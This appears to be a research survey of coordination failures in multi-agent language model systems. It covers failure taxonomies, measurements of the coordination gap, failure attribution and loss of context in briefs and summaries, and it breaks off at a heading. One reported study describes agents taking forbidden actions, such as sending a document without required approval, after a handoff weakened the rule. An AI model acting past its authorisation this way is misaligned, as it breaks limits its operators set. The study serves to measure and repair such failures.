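# Coordination failures in multi-agent language model systems as a limit on aggregate capability

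## How agents are combined and what counts as a coordination failure

A multi-agent language model system is a group of language model copies that work on one task and pass text or files to each other or to a common collection point. Developers build these systems for programming, web research and scientific work because they expect that a group can do more than any one of its members. The group often does less, partly because of the models and partly because of how the system divides the work.

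*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a small programming job in which a software library needs two new features. One makes images mutable, so that a program can change them in place, and the other adds backups. Both require changes to the same stretch of code, which converts an image into a form that can be stored.

One agent can do the whole job. An agent is a language model that repeatedly chooses an action, such as opening a file or running a test, and reads the result before choosing the next. Its context is the text it can take into account at a given moment, including its instructions, the files it has opened and the results of earlier actions. The context has a maximum length, the context window, measured in tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. Tokens also serve as a measure of how much computation a run used. A model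 cannot open a file by itself. It needs a harness, the software that supplies prompts, tools and memory and, where there are several agents, the rules by which they interact. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agentic language model as a model plus a harness. The single agent reads the storage code once and writes both features, and its decisions about the first are still in its context when it starts the second.

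When two agents get the job, the harness starts two instances of the same model, each with its own context and copy of the code, and assigns one feature to each. Both instances are as skilled as before, but neither has the other's edits in its context unless a message includes them. At the end, a merge program combines their changes, and the tests for both features run on the result.

### Four arrangements

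*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes a team by its agents, the environment they act in, who sends messages to whom, and the policy that combines their outputs and ends the run. Most existing systems resemble one of four arrangements.

Independent attempts are the simplest arrangement. Each instance works alone on the whole task and produces a complete answer. In the programming job, five instances would each write both features. A separate step then produces the final result by taking a majority vote, joining the answers together, or keeping the best one, so no instance decides anything for the group. The last method, called best-of-N, where N is the number of attempts, requires a way to recognise the best answer, such as a set of tests.

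In an orchestrator-worker system, one lead agent divides the task, sends each worker a brief (a message assigning its subtask) and combines the results. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes this process in the company's web research product. The lead agent drafts a plan and saves it to a memory outside its context, because the system cuts off any context longer than 200,000 tokens. It then starts several workers, which search in parallel and return condensed findings. After reading these, the lead agent either starts more workers or writes the answer, and another agent then adds the citations to the answer. Each worker therefore sees its brief and the pages it has found, but not the other workers' findings, while the lead agent works from the workers' summaries. As of June 2025, the lead agent also had to wait for each batch of workers to finish and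 could not redirect them while they ran.

In role-based systems, the developer decides in advance what each agent does and in what order. A planner might write a specification, a programmer turn it into code, and a reviewer comment on the code. *When Agents Coordinate* (2026) gives ChatDev and MetaGPT, two frameworks that imitate software companies, as examples of fixed roles in a prescribed order. Each agent works mainly from the previous stage's output, and the last stage's output is the team's result.

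Peer agents work side by side without a leader. Each sees its own part of the work, and they communicate through messages or a shared workspace. The two agents that added one feature each were peers. How peers' results are combined depends on the task. In multi-agent debate, a format for questions with a single answer, the developer fixes who reads whose answer and for how many rounds, and the agents look for a consensus. In programming, a merge program joins the files, but it detects only whether edits overlap, which is weak evidence of whether they make sense together.

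Many products mix these forms. The research system above ends an orchestrated search with a fixed citation role, and Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* recommends pairing an agent that generates with one that verifies when the work has explicit quality criteria. Every added channel adds overhead. If one agent takes up to *k* steps, *n* independent agents make on the order of *nk* model calls, and an orchestrator or a debate that runs for *r* rounds raises this to about *rnk*. Kim and colleagues measured overheads relative to a single agent of 58% for independent attempts, 263% for peers, 285% for orchestrated teams and 515% for a hybrid with both an orchestrator and peer messages. They also distinguish communication (passing messages) from coordination (directing what the agents do), and a team can exchange many messages without coordinating its work.

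### Speed, computation and checking

People run many instances to save time, to use more total computation on a problem, or to have one instance check another. A failure that removes one of these benefits may leave the others intact.

Running agents in parallel shortens the time a task takes. Anthropic reports that complex research queries took up to 90% less time once the lead agent started three to five workers at once and each worker used three or more tools at once. Part of that saving came from parallel tool use, which a single agent could also do. Less time is saved when workers duplicate each other's work or when conflicting results have to be fixed, and a lead agent that waits for every worker can't continue until the slowest one finishes. These problems can slow the system without making the final answer worse.

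A group of instances can also use more tokens than fit into one context window. In Anthropic's analysis of BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance. The company's multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, while single agents used about 4 times as many. On an internal research test, a team with a Claude Opus 4 lead and Claude Sonnet 4 workers outperformed a single Claude Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. Anthropic attributes the success of such teams mainly to the number of tokens they use, so this result is weak evidence that dividing the work itself helped. Lost information harms this second benefit most. If a worker reads for an hour but leaves the decisive finding out of its summary, the team cannot use the result of that computation.

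*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) lists cross-checking, greater capacity and parallel exploration among the reasons researchers expect teams to be useful in science. A verifier is an agent, test or program that checks work before the system accepts it. Its value depends on whether it makes different mistakes from the agent whose work it checks. Suppose a programming agent leaves a bug in 10 of 100 jobs and a reviewing agent overlooks one bug in five. If their errors are unrelated, 2 faulty jobs get through. If the reviewer overlooks the kind of bug that the programmer makes, all 10 get through. Two instances of one model share their training, so a developer cannot assume that their errors are unrelated.

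### The coordination gap

The coordination gap is the score of one agent that has the whole task and all the information, minus the score of a team among which the experimenter divides them:

gap = solo score − team score

Suppose one agent completes 80% of a set of tasks and a team completes 50%. The team's score is 30 percentage points lower, a loss of 37.5% of the solo score. Expressing the loss as a share of the solo score makes models of different strength comparable. A weaker model that falls from 40% alone to 25% in a team loses only 15 points, but that is also 37.5% of its solo score. Khatua and colleagues call the difference between the solo and team scores the coordination gap. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) call it a tax in *The Collaboration Tax* and average each score over 50 runs.

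The solo agent must receive all the information, because otherwise the comparison measures the value of the missing facts. If the experimenter gave the solo agent in the example only half the information, its score might drop to 45%. The team, at 50%, would then look 5 points better than one agent, even though it scores 30 points below a solo agent with all the information. The tasks must also be ones that a single agent can usually solve. If it solves only 5% of them, the team can score at most 5 points lower, however badly it works together. Sun and colleagues therefore built 32 puzzle tasks, such as mazes and meeting schedules, which they intended a single agent to solve at a high rate (two fell short of this). They split each puzzle so that neither half alone determines the answer.

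It is unclear how much of this gap comes from coordination, because combining two partial descriptions of a maze is a reasoning problem even for a single agent. Sun and colleagues therefore added a control in which one agent received both halves, in the same partial form that a pair would see. The table gives mean scores over eleven models, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Type of puzzle | One agent, whole puzzle | One agent, both halves | Two agents, one half each | Share of the loss due to coordination |
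|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial (mazes, routes) | 0.748 | 0.699 | 0.426 | 85% |
| Relational (family trees, graphs) | 0.897 | 0.869 | 0.697 | 86% |
| Constraints (schedules, seating plans) | 0.867 | 0.841 | 0.738 | 80% |

A single agent lost very little by having to merge the halves, and most of the loss appeared only when the halves were in two separate contexts. The experiment used generated puzzles and teams of two, so its percentages do not transfer to larger teams or to ordinary office work. *The Specification Gap* (2026) also reports losses in code generation, where two agents scored roughly 25 to 39 percentage points below one agent and more detailed specifications did not close the gap.

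The gap is an imperfect measure. When the material exceeds any single context window, the solo score loses its meaning, yet Anthropic lists such tasks among those that suit teams. The gap is also a net figure, so a team that loses information in its messages but catches other errors through review may have a gap of zero. The gap is negative when the team outscores the single agent.

A team can also be compared with its best member, which helps show whether the team uses the expertise it contains. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) makes this comparison and reports losses of up to 41.1%. Comparing a team with a single agent under the same limit on total computation helps show whether the team is a good use of tokens.

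### Which failures count

A coordination failure arises because a system divides work or information among agents, not because the task is too hard for a single agent. A failed run counts as a coordination failure if the same model would not have made the mistake with the whole task and all the information in one context.

A worker agent with a complete brief and all the files it needs may still call a library function that does not exist. This error, known as a hallucination, is not a coordination failure, since an agent working alone can make it too. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) sort failures into 14 kinds in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* and likewise acknowledge that some stem from limits of the model itself. But if the worker invented the function because its brief left out the name of the real one, the error is a coordination failure. The faulty code may look the same in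 both cases, so an investigator also has to read the messages.

A missing fact counts as a coordination failure if another agent on the team had it. In one run that Cemri and colleagues describe, a phone agent did not pass on the required username format, the supervising agent did not ask for it, and repeated logins failed. A single agent would have had the format in its context. If no agent could have obtained the format, the fault would lie with the task description, and a single agent would probably have failed too.

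The combined result can also be wrong when each worker has done its own part correctly. In the programming job, the backup feature might pass all its tests while relying on stored images never changing, and the mutability feature might pass its own tests but let those images change. The conflict appears only when the features are combined, so this is the clearest case of a coordination failure, provided that a joint solution exists. If two features contradict each other, no arrangement of agents can deliver both. Khatua and colleagues ruled this out by writing, for each pool of features, one solution that passes all the tests.

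Some failures have both individual and coordination causes. For example, a worker agent hallucinates, and a reviewer agent approves the result because it was never given the specification. The hallucination is an individual failure, but it reaches the user because of a coordination failure. Either a better model or a better handover could have prevented the damage.

Aggregate capability is what a group of instances achieves together. Adding instances can raise or lower it, though more instances would always help on divisible tasks if dividing the work had no overhead. On matched budgets, Kim and colleagues found that an orchestrated team raised the average score on a financial analysis test from 0.349 to 0.631, a gain of 80.8%. On a planning test, however, independent agents scored 0.170 against 0.568 for a single agent, a loss of 70.0%. The question is whether aggregate capability grows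 with the number of instances and, where it does not, whether the cause is the models, the way people connect them, or the division of work itself.

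## What annotated records of failed runs show

To find out why a team of agents failed, someone has to read its trace, the log of messages, tool calls and results from the run. Cemri and colleagues, a group based at the University of California, Berkeley, studied traces from seven frameworks. The latest version of their study, from October 2025, covers 1,642 traces. MetaGPT, ChatDev and HyperAgent imitate teams of software engineers. In AppWorld, a supervisor directs agents that each operate one service, such as email or music. Magentic-One and OpenManus are general-purpose assistants. AG2 is a toolkit that the researchers used to build, among other things, a team for mathematics problems.

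### Fourteen failure modes

The researchers first read about 150 traces without a fixed list of categories. They named the problems they found, compared their labels and revised the definitions until different readers applied them in the same way. The result is MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, which has 14 failure modes in three categories. Human annotators reached an agreement of 0.88 on Cohen's kappa, a measure that discounts agreement by chance:

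κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa's discount for chance agreement matters when a failure mode is rare. Suppose two annotators each mark a mode in 10 of 100 runs. If they chose those runs at random, they would still agree on about 82 of the 100, mostly because both left them unmarked, and kappa would be 0. To reach a kappa of 0.88, they would have to agree on about 98.

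To label the full set, the researchers gave the definitions to a language model, which agreed with human labels at a kappa of 0.77. In the example, the model and a person would agree on about 96 runs and disagree on twice as many as two people would. Kappa measures whether readers understand a definition in the same way, not whether the behaviour they marked caused the run to fail.

The table gives each mode's share of all failure labels. The last column, which is not part of MAST, marks whether an agent working alone could show the same behaviour, judging by the mode's definition.

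| Category | Failure mode | What happens | Share | Possible in a lone agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System design | Disobeying the task specification | The work violates a stated requirement | 11.8% | Yes |
| System design | Disobeying the role specification | An agent acts outside its assigned role | 1.5% | No |
| System design | Step repetition | An agent redoes finished steps | 15.7% | Yes |
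| System design | Loss of conversation history | Recent exchanges drop out of the context | 2.8% | Yes |
| System design | Unawareness of termination conditions | Work continues when it should stop | 12.4% | Yes |
| Misalignment between agents | Conversation reset | A dialogue restarts without reason | 2.2% | Yes |
| Misalignment between agents | Failure to ask for clarification | An agent guesses at unclear or missing data | 6.8% | Yes |
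| Misalignment between agents | Task derailment | The work drifts away from the objective | 7.4% | Yes |
| Misalignment between agents | Information withholding | An agent keeps back facts that others need | 0.85% | No |
| Misalignment between agents | Ignoring another agent's input | An agent disregards a colleague's contribution | 1.9% | No |
| Misalignment between agents | Reasoning-action mismatch | An agent's action contradicts its reasoning | 13.2% | Yes |
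| Verification | Premature termination | The run ends before the work is complete | 6.2% | Yes |
| Verification | No or incomplete verification | Nobody checks the result properly | 8.2% | Yes |
| Verification | Incorrect verification | A check takes place but reaches the wrong verdict | 9.1% | Yes |

System design accounts for about 44% of the labels, misalignment between agents for 32% and verification for 24%. The April 2025 version of the study gave different shares and called the first category "specification issues". A run can have several labels, so these shares don't measure how often runs failed.

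### The missing username format

The failed phone logins mentioned earlier come from an AppWorld trace. The supervisor receives the task and holds the user's name, contact details and passwords. The phone agent has the documentation for the phone service but needs a username from the supervisor to log in.

The phone agent never mentioned the required format, the supervisor never asked for it, and the task failed. The harness included instructions for the service agents to ask the supervisor when something was unclear, but in this run the supervisor was the agent that didn't know the format.

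MAST classes the phone agent's silence as information withholding. The supervisor's part fits failure to ask for clarification, so a single exchange can receive two labels. Cemri and colleagues argue that agents often misjudge what other agents need to know, and that standard message formats will not be enough to fix this. They note that such errors occur even when agents in the same framework write to each other in ordinary language. In this run, however, an error message that stated the required format might have been enough.

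Withholding is the rarest failure mode in the table, but the line between it and reasoning-action mismatch is unclear. In a HyperAgent run on a bug in the plotting library matplotlib, a navigator agent worked out a possible fix but sent the planner only code excerpts. The annotators recorded this as withholding. In another run, on the code checker pylint, the navigator also found a fix but sent the planner only the location of the code, and the annotators recorded a reasoning-action mismatch. If they often labeled such cases this way, the 13.2% for mismatches includes some cases in which one agent did not pass on information that another needed.

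### Why the shares do not measure the cost of coordination

Step repetition and reasoning-action mismatch together make up 28.9% of the labels, and both can occur with only one agent. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, a synthesis of 27 papers on agent failures, Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026) describe web agents that got stuck in loops during long tasks and programming agents that repeated failed tool calls. They attribute these failures to task length, not teamwork. They also cite evidence that models tend to invent missing values instead of asking the user for them, which in a team would count as failure to ask for clarification.

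Only three of the modes require a second agent or role by definition: disobeying a role, withholding information and ignoring another agent's input. Together they account for 4.25% of the labels. This share doesn't measure how many failures coordination problems cause, because dividing the work can also cause the other modes. For example, a planner that is never told a subtask is finished may assign it again, and an annotator would record step repetition. The labels alone therefore can't show whether coordination problems explain a small part of the failures or most of them.

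Some of the examples Cemri and colleagues publish are plainly individual errors. In one AG2 run, the problem mentioned 20 fish without giving their price, and the model added $20 to the bill. The annotators recorded this as missing verification. A second agent could have caught the mistake, but a single agent could just as easily have made it. In another AG2 run, the assistant correctly concluded that a problem lacked enough information to solve it, but its partner kept sending the same instruction to continue. A better stopping rule in the harness would have ended that exchange.

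A single-agent control would help separate these causes. Annotators could apply the same definitions to runs in which the model worked alone, then compare frequencies to see which failure modes became more common when the work was divided. Cemri and colleagues count failure modes without such a control, although one was feasible for at least one framework because they derived their AppWorld team from a single agent that comes with the benchmark. Sun and colleagues included one in their puzzle experiments, but they compared scores rather than types of failure.

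The labels also don't reliably indicate harm. In a smaller analysis, the annotating model labelled ChatDev and MetaGPT runs without knowing whether they had succeeded. Step repetition appeared in 20% of both successful and failed ChatDev runs. In MetaGPT, 33.3% of successful runs violated the task specification, compared with 16.7% of failed runs. Information withholding appeared only in failed runs, and Cemri and colleagues count it among the critical errors. But the percentages suggest samples as small as 10 successful and 20 failed ChatDev runs, in which case withholding occurred once. Because a common failure mode can be mostly harmless and a rare one serious, the shares don't measure how much harm each mode does.

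Task difficulty also affects how often each type of failure is labeled. With the same AG2 setup and GPT-4o, system design labels rose from 0.53 per run on school mathematics to 1.19 on olympiad problems, while labels for misalignment between agents fell from 1.33 to 1.21. The category names therefore describe where an error shows up and are weak evidence of where it came from.

Comparisons within the dataset are more informative than the pooled shares, which depend on how many traces each framework and model contributes. Cemri and colleagues also annotated 400 traces from two open models, each run in both ChatDev and MetaGPT. With Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, they recorded unawareness of termination conditions 94 times in ChatDev and 3 times in MetaGPT. This is good evidence that the framework matters, because the model stayed the same. With the much smaller CodeLlama-7B, they recorded the same failure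 76 times in MetaGPT, which shows that a weak model can fail at a point where a stronger one rarely does in the same framework.

The shares also do not describe current systems, because the traces come from GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and other models of that period or earlier. In MetaGPT, GPT-4o produced 39% fewer system design failures than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which shows how much the rates can differ even between models of similar age. The 14 definitions may still be useful for describing failures in newer systems, even if the frequencies have changed.

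Albayaydh and colleagues take the overlap between MAST and other taxonomies as support for their own taxonomy. The overlap only weakly corroborates MAST, because they built their taxonomy partly from MAST's 14 failure modes. Only two of the 27 papers in their synthesis deal mainly with coordination among agents.

### Repairs to ChatDev and AG2

Cemri and colleagues also tried to repair two of the systems without changing the underlying model. The results are stronger evidence than the labels because they show what happens when the suspected cause changes. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

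| Version | ChatDev, 32 programs | ChatDev, HumanEval | AG2 with GPT-4 | AG2 with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 25.0 | 89.6 | 84.75 | 84.25 |
| Clearer prompts | 34.4 | 90.3 | 89.75 | 89.00 |
| New workflow | 40.6 | 91.5 | 85.50 | 88.83 |

In the original version of ChatDev, the agent in the role of product chief sometimes ended a discussion with the chief executive before the two had covered all the requirements. Revised prompts allowed only the superior agent to end a conversation and told the tester to look for edge cases. With these prompts, ChatDev completed 11 programs instead of 8 from a custom set of 32, which included a chess game and a body mass calculator. This raised its success rate by 9.4 percentage points.

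The second repair brought the total to 13 programs, 15.6 percentage points above the original rate. In the main text, Cemri and colleagues attribute this gain to an added check of the high-level objective. Reviewers in the original ChatDev often made only superficial checks, such as whether the code compiled, and passed a chess program that did not follow the rules of chess. The appendix describes a larger change, in which the workflow became a loop that ends when the chief technology officer agent confirms that the program satisfies all reviews, or when it reaches a maximum number of rounds.

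The loop gives the agents more attempts and probably uses more tokens, so the gain may not come from better checking alone. The sample also has only 32 tasks, so a success rate of 25% has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, and the study gives no error range for the ChatDev results. On HumanEval, a standard test of short programming problems, the two repairs added only 0.7 and 1.9 points, but the original system already solved nearly 90% of the problems, which left little room for improvement.

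For AG2, the researchers drew 200 problems from GSM-Plus, a set of altered school mathematics problems, and repeated each test six times. A better-structured prompt that also told the agents to verify their answer added about 5 points with both GPT-4 and GPT-4o. A new workflow that divided the job among a problem solver, a programmer and a verifier gave no statistically significant gain with GPT-4 (p = 0.4) but added 4.6 points with GPT-4o (p = 0.03).

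In AG2, the extra roles did no better than the improved prompt. An instruction to check one's work could also help a single agent, so the gain from that prompt is weak evidence about coordination. The ChatDev prompts are more relevant to coordination because they changed who may end a discussion. Cemri and colleagues conclude that system design can improve results without a change of model, and the figures support this. They also conjecture that better models alone will not remove all 14 kinds of failure. They did not consider their repairs sufficient, and even the best version of ChatDev failed on 19 of the 32 programs.

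### Finding the responsible agent and step

A MAST label gives the kind of mistake that occurred somewhere in a run, but a developer repairing the system also needs to know which mistake made the run fail. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) use the term "failure attribution" for finding the agent and step responsible for a failure. Their dataset, Who&When, contains 184 failed runs from 127 systems. According to *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026), 126 of the runs come from algorithm-assembled teams and 58 from Magentic-One, a hand-designed system.

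Zhang and colleagues define a decisive error by imagining a correction. Let *Z* be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. Take a failed run τ and replace the action of agent *i* at step *t* with a correct one. Leave the earlier steps as they are and adjust the later ones accordingly. The error is decisive if

Z(τ) = 1 and Z(corrected τ) = 0

If several errors meet this condition, the earliest one counts as decisive. The definition resembles the test for a coordination failure, which also depends on whether the run would have gone differently under other conditions. But the correction here is to a single action, not to how the work is divided. If a web-browsing agent misreads a page, its error can be decisive even if an agent working alone would have made the same mistake.

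Three experts spent 84 hours on the annotation. They reached their verdicts by reading and discussion, and each was unsure about 15% to 30% of their own first labels. Zhang and colleagues then tested whether a language model could make the same judgments, mainly using GPT-4o. When given the whole log at once, the model identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases on average. It found the responsible step more often when given the log one step at a time, but still in only 14.2% of cases, compared with about 12% for random guesses. On logs of 93 to 130 steps, accuracy fell almost to zero.

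Naming the right agent is easier than finding the right step because an agent may act many times in a run. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) notes that a guess can land on the wrong step and still name the right agent. Inaccurate verdicts on single runs can still be useful in aggregate. In the Magentic-One logs, all three methods that Zhang and colleagues tested attributed failures to the web-browsing agent most often, as did the human annotators.

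*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) disputes the assumption that each failure has one correct cause. Three experts independently judged every step of 289 runs. Of the steps that at least one expert flagged as a cause of failure, only 16.2% were flagged by all three, and 56.1% were flagged by just one. Some of this disagreement was about strategy. An expert who thinks the team should have searched the web first will fault different steps from one who accepts that it started by writing code.

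When In and colleagues scored models on how well they ranked the steps that the experts flagged, the models did far better than chance. On the hand-designed system, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 against 0.13 for a random ranking, where 1 is a perfect match. They attribute the poor results on Who&When to the single-cause assumption, not to a lack of ability in the models. Newer models and a more forgiving score may also have contributed to the better results, so the two sets of results are hard to compare. The low agreement among the experts matters more for counting causes. In and colleagues deliberately gave their experts no common view of the correct strategy, which probably increased the disagreement, but developers who read a trace often lack one too.

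A stricter rule can reduce the ambiguity, but it may also change which agent is blamed. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looks for the point at which a run could no longer recover. Suppose a research agent invents a fact and a verifier accepts it. Under Zhang and colleagues' rule, the research agent made the decisive error, because correcting its action would have saved the run. Chen and colleagues blame the verifier, because the run could still have succeeded until the check failed. The choice of rule would therefore determine whether this trace counts as an individual mistake or a failure of checking. Annotators using Chen and colleagues' rule agreed moderately well before discussion. Krippendorff's alpha, another measure that corrects for chance, was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step.

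Chen and colleagues collected 220 failed runs from three systems. Orchestrators and planners were responsible for 18% to 29% of the failures, often because they divided the task badly or chose the wrong agent. Agents that acted on the outside world, such as by browsing the web or editing code, were responsible for roughly half. One of the three systems, SWE-Agent, is a single agent that repairs software. Its failures clustered in the early steps, when it planned the work, as did those of the multi-agent system Magentic-One, so bad planning is not limited to teams of agents. However, SWE-Agent cannot serve as a control for the other two systems because they worked on general research questions rather than software.

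Chen and colleagues also recorded what each agent had in its context when it acted. If an output ignores an important fact, only the recorded input shows whether the agent overlooked the fact or never received it. Who&When contains only the agents' outputs, and they estimate that this rules out a reliable verdict in at least 21% of its cases. When they gave a model the complete records of their own runs, it found the responsible agent in 65.9% of cases and the step in 30.3%. With only the outputs, the figures fell to 54% and 17%.

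## How context is lost in briefs, messages and summaries

In an orchestrator-worker system, a fact from the user's request passes through several texts before it affects the answer. The lead agent writes a plan and then a brief, the worker reads its sources and writes a summary, and the lead agent writes the answer from the summaries. At each step, an agent shortens a text, and the next agent usually sees only the shorter version.

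### One requirement from request to answer

Suppose a small carmaker asks a research system which company could supply a control chip. Early in the conversation, the carmaker mentions that the chip must have a safety certificate for use in cars.

The lead agent plans to compare suppliers by price, delivery time and certification. This turns certification from a requirement into a point of comparison, so uncertified suppliers are no longer ruled out. The lead agent then briefs a worker to find suppliers that can deliver within 12 weeks. The brief doesn't mention certification, so the worker has no reason to look for it.

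The worker reads on a supplier's website that only the company's older factory holds the certificate and only its newer one can deliver in ten weeks. In its summary, the worker writes that the supplier is certified and delivers in ten weeks. The lead agent concludes that the company meets both criteria and recommends it, although no certified chip would arrive in time. An agent working alone could also have misread the website, but it would have had the user's condition in its context while reading.

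In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, Yiheng Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how often a requirement weakens when one agent passes it to another. In their simulated office tasks, a reviewing agent correctly noted that an action, such as sending a document to an outside company, lacked a required approval. A model then wrote a handoff, and another agent used it to choose an action without seeing the full policy. When the handoff repeated the original statement unchanged, no agent took a forbidden action. When the model folded the requirement into an existing plan, the requirement no longer read as mandatory in 65.3% of cases, and the next agent took the forbidden action in 29.2%. When the model deferred responsibility for the approval, the figures rose to 76.7% and 60.8%.

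These rates do not show how often ordinary systems fail, because the researchers chose conditions that put pressure on the requirement and instructed the acting agent not to stop for a caveat alone. They then took 64 handoffs, most of them damaged, and restored the full description of the obstacle: the instruction to stop, the missing approval, who could grant it and what to do in the meantime. The rate of forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to zero. A prompt telling the acting agent to check for authorisation reduced the rate to 1.6% but did not repair the handoffs. A test of only the final action would miss that damage, and another agent could still act on it later.

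### Vague briefs in Anthropic's research system

In early versions of Anthropic's research system, the lead agent sometimes sent workers a brief as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". One worker then investigated the 2021 shortage of chips for cars, while two others both investigated supply chains in 2025. The brief didn't specify a time period or divide the work, and the workers couldn't see each other's searches, so none of them could notice the overlap.

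Anthropic responded by prompting the lead agent to give each worker an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear limits to its subtask. The new prompt also ties effort to difficulty. A simple fact-finding task gets one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls, a comparison gets two to four workers with 10 to 15 calls each, and complex research can get more than ten workers. Early versions had sometimes started 50 workers for a simple query. Anthropic does not report how much duplicated work the new prompt prevented.

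Even with imperfect briefs, the team far outperformed a single agent on Anthropic's internal test. For example, it succeeded when asked to list all board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. A worker looking up one company's board needs almost nothing from the other workers, so a short brief is enough. The team also had more computation, since Anthropic's teams typically use nearly four times as many tokens as a single agent.

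On BrowseComp, token use alone explained 80% of the variance in scores, and adding the number of tool calls and the choice of model raised that to 95%. The quality of briefs may still matter, even though little of the variance seems left for it to explain, because a good brief may let a team spend more tokens usefully. Its effect would then be counted as part of the effect of token use. More tokens didn't make up for a less capable model either, since upgrading to Claude Sonnet 4 brought a larger gain than doubling the token budget of Claude Sonnet 3.7.

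Newer models still leave necessary details out of briefs. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a test in which models build AI agents, an orchestrator hands the programming work to a subagent through two free-text fields, for the task and its context. Its instructions tell it to include relevant context but not to copy the interface (the exact form in which the finished program must exchange data) word for word. Necessary details were missing from the brief in 29 of 292 builds (9.9%), including one led by Claude Opus 4.8.

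Most of the damage was in tasks on compliance review, whose description has no separate section on the interface. In those tasks, the affected builds averaged 0.18, compared with 0.44 for the rest. The missing details may not explain the whole difference, because an orchestrator that writes a poor brief may also make other mistakes. But 9.9% is a lower bound, because it excludes details that the orchestrator supplied only after the subagent had written the code. An agent that reads the specification and writes the code itself has no such handoff.

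Results can also lose detail on the way back. In jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), the host compares splitting a task among agents to a game of telephone, and Anthropic uses the same comparison for findings that reach the user only through the lead agent. Anthropic recommends that workers save reports, code or data in files and send the lead agent only a reference, so that a later agent can open the original. In the carmaker example, a saved table of factories, certificates and delivery times would have kept the decisive facts together if the worker had recorded all three and the lead agent had opened the file.

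### Cognition's argument for full traces

*Don't Build Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2025) draws a broader conclusion from the same kind of failure. Walden Yan, a co-founder of Cognition, which makes the programming agent Devin, published the essay the day before Anthropic described its research system. In his example, a lead agent divides the job of copying the game Flappy Bird between two workers. One builds a background that looks like Super Mario Bros., and the other builds a bird that moves nothing like the original.

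Yan argued that giving both workers the user's request wouldn't be enough, because in practice the request emerges from a longer conversation, and the lead agent may have called several tools before deciding how to divide the work. Any detail from the conversation or the tool calls can affect what a subtask means. He therefore advised developers to "share full agent traces, not just individual messages". Even with full traces, workers that run at the same time can't see each other's decisions as they're made, so their work can still conflict.

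Yan preferred a single agent that does the work in sequence. If the task outgrows the agent's context, a separate model compresses the history into key details, events and decisions, which Yan described as hard to get right. A long task in this design therefore also involves a lossy summary, but the summary connects stages of one agent's work rather than several agents working in parallel.

Anthropic and Cognition disagreed less than Yan's title suggests. Anthropic also considered teams of agents poorly suited to work in which they all need the same context or depend heavily on one another, and it said that most programming has fewer tasks that can run in parallel than research does. Yan accepted subagents that answer a well-defined question without writing code. Subagents in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, usually worked this way at the time. An example of such a question is who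 sits on a company's board.

Cognition has since begun to sell a version of Devin in which one agent divides a large task among several others (*Devin can now Manage Devins*, March 2026). The workers start with clean contexts because a single agent's focus deteriorates as material accumulates. The coordinating agent can read the workers' full trajectories, but they don't receive the coordinator's.

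Yan (2026) reported in *Multi-Agents* that teams of agents work best when one agent makes all the changes and the others advise it. How much context an adviser should get depends on its job. When a weaker model consults a stronger one, Cognition passes on a copy of the weaker model's full context, because a selection might omit something the stronger model needs. But a reviewer finds more problems when it starts without the coding agent's context. Yan attributes this partly to "context rot", the tendency of models to make worse decisions as their contexts grow.

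The managing agents wrote briefs that assumed workers knew things only the managers knew, and that gave overly detailed instructions about code the managers did not know well. By default, workers did not send their discoveries to the manager for other workers to use. In 2025, Yan had expected the problem of passing context between agents to disappear "for free" as single agents got better at communicating with people. In 2026, he wrote that each of these faults had taken dedicated work to fix and that the remaining open problems were all communication problems. He still expected the next generation of models to start improving on them.

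Both companies sell the systems they describe, and neither published a controlled comparison of short briefs with full traces. Their accounts are good evidence that these failures occur in real products, but weak evidence of how much harm they cause.

### Half a maze each

The effect of lost context is easier to measure in puzzles, because the researcher knows exactly what each agent needed to tell the other. Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025), in *The Collaboration Gap*, used six-by-six mazes. They made two copies of each map and hid about half the squares in each, so that only the two copies together showed the whole maze. In two conditions, a single agent received either the full map or both partial copies. In the third, two agents received one partial copy each and had to agree on every move. They had up to 50 turns and could write in any form.

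The score gave partial credit:

score = (*a* − *b*) / *a*

Here, *a* is the length of the shortest route and *b* is the remaining distance from the last valid position to the goal. A pair that stopped two steps short on an eight-step route would score 0.75.

About half of the 32 models solved nearly every maze when they had the full map. About a third of the models scored lower when they had to combine two partial maps. When two instances of the same model each had one partial map, almost every model scored lower than it did alone.

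In one run, two instances of Grok 3 used the same coordinates for different squares because one put the row first and the other put the column first. The start (1,1) and the goal (5,5) are the same in either order, so the agents had no early sign of the misunderstanding.

OpenAI's o3 usually prevented such confusion by defining a coordinate system and asking for the missing squares in its first message. The weaker GPT-4.1-mini explained only what the map symbols meant. Together, the two models scored 0.77 when o3 wrote first and 0.62 when GPT-4.1-mini did. In the second case, o3 partly adopted its partner's looser format.

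Davidson and colleagues also had o3 write the opening message, then replaced o3 with another instance of the weaker model. This raised the weaker model's score substantially, even though o3 had seen only half the map and so could not have revealed the route. Bringing o3 in after a long exchange between two weak models helped less. A clear opening therefore accounted for a good part of the difference between strong and weak pairs, at least in this maze.

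### The collaboration tax

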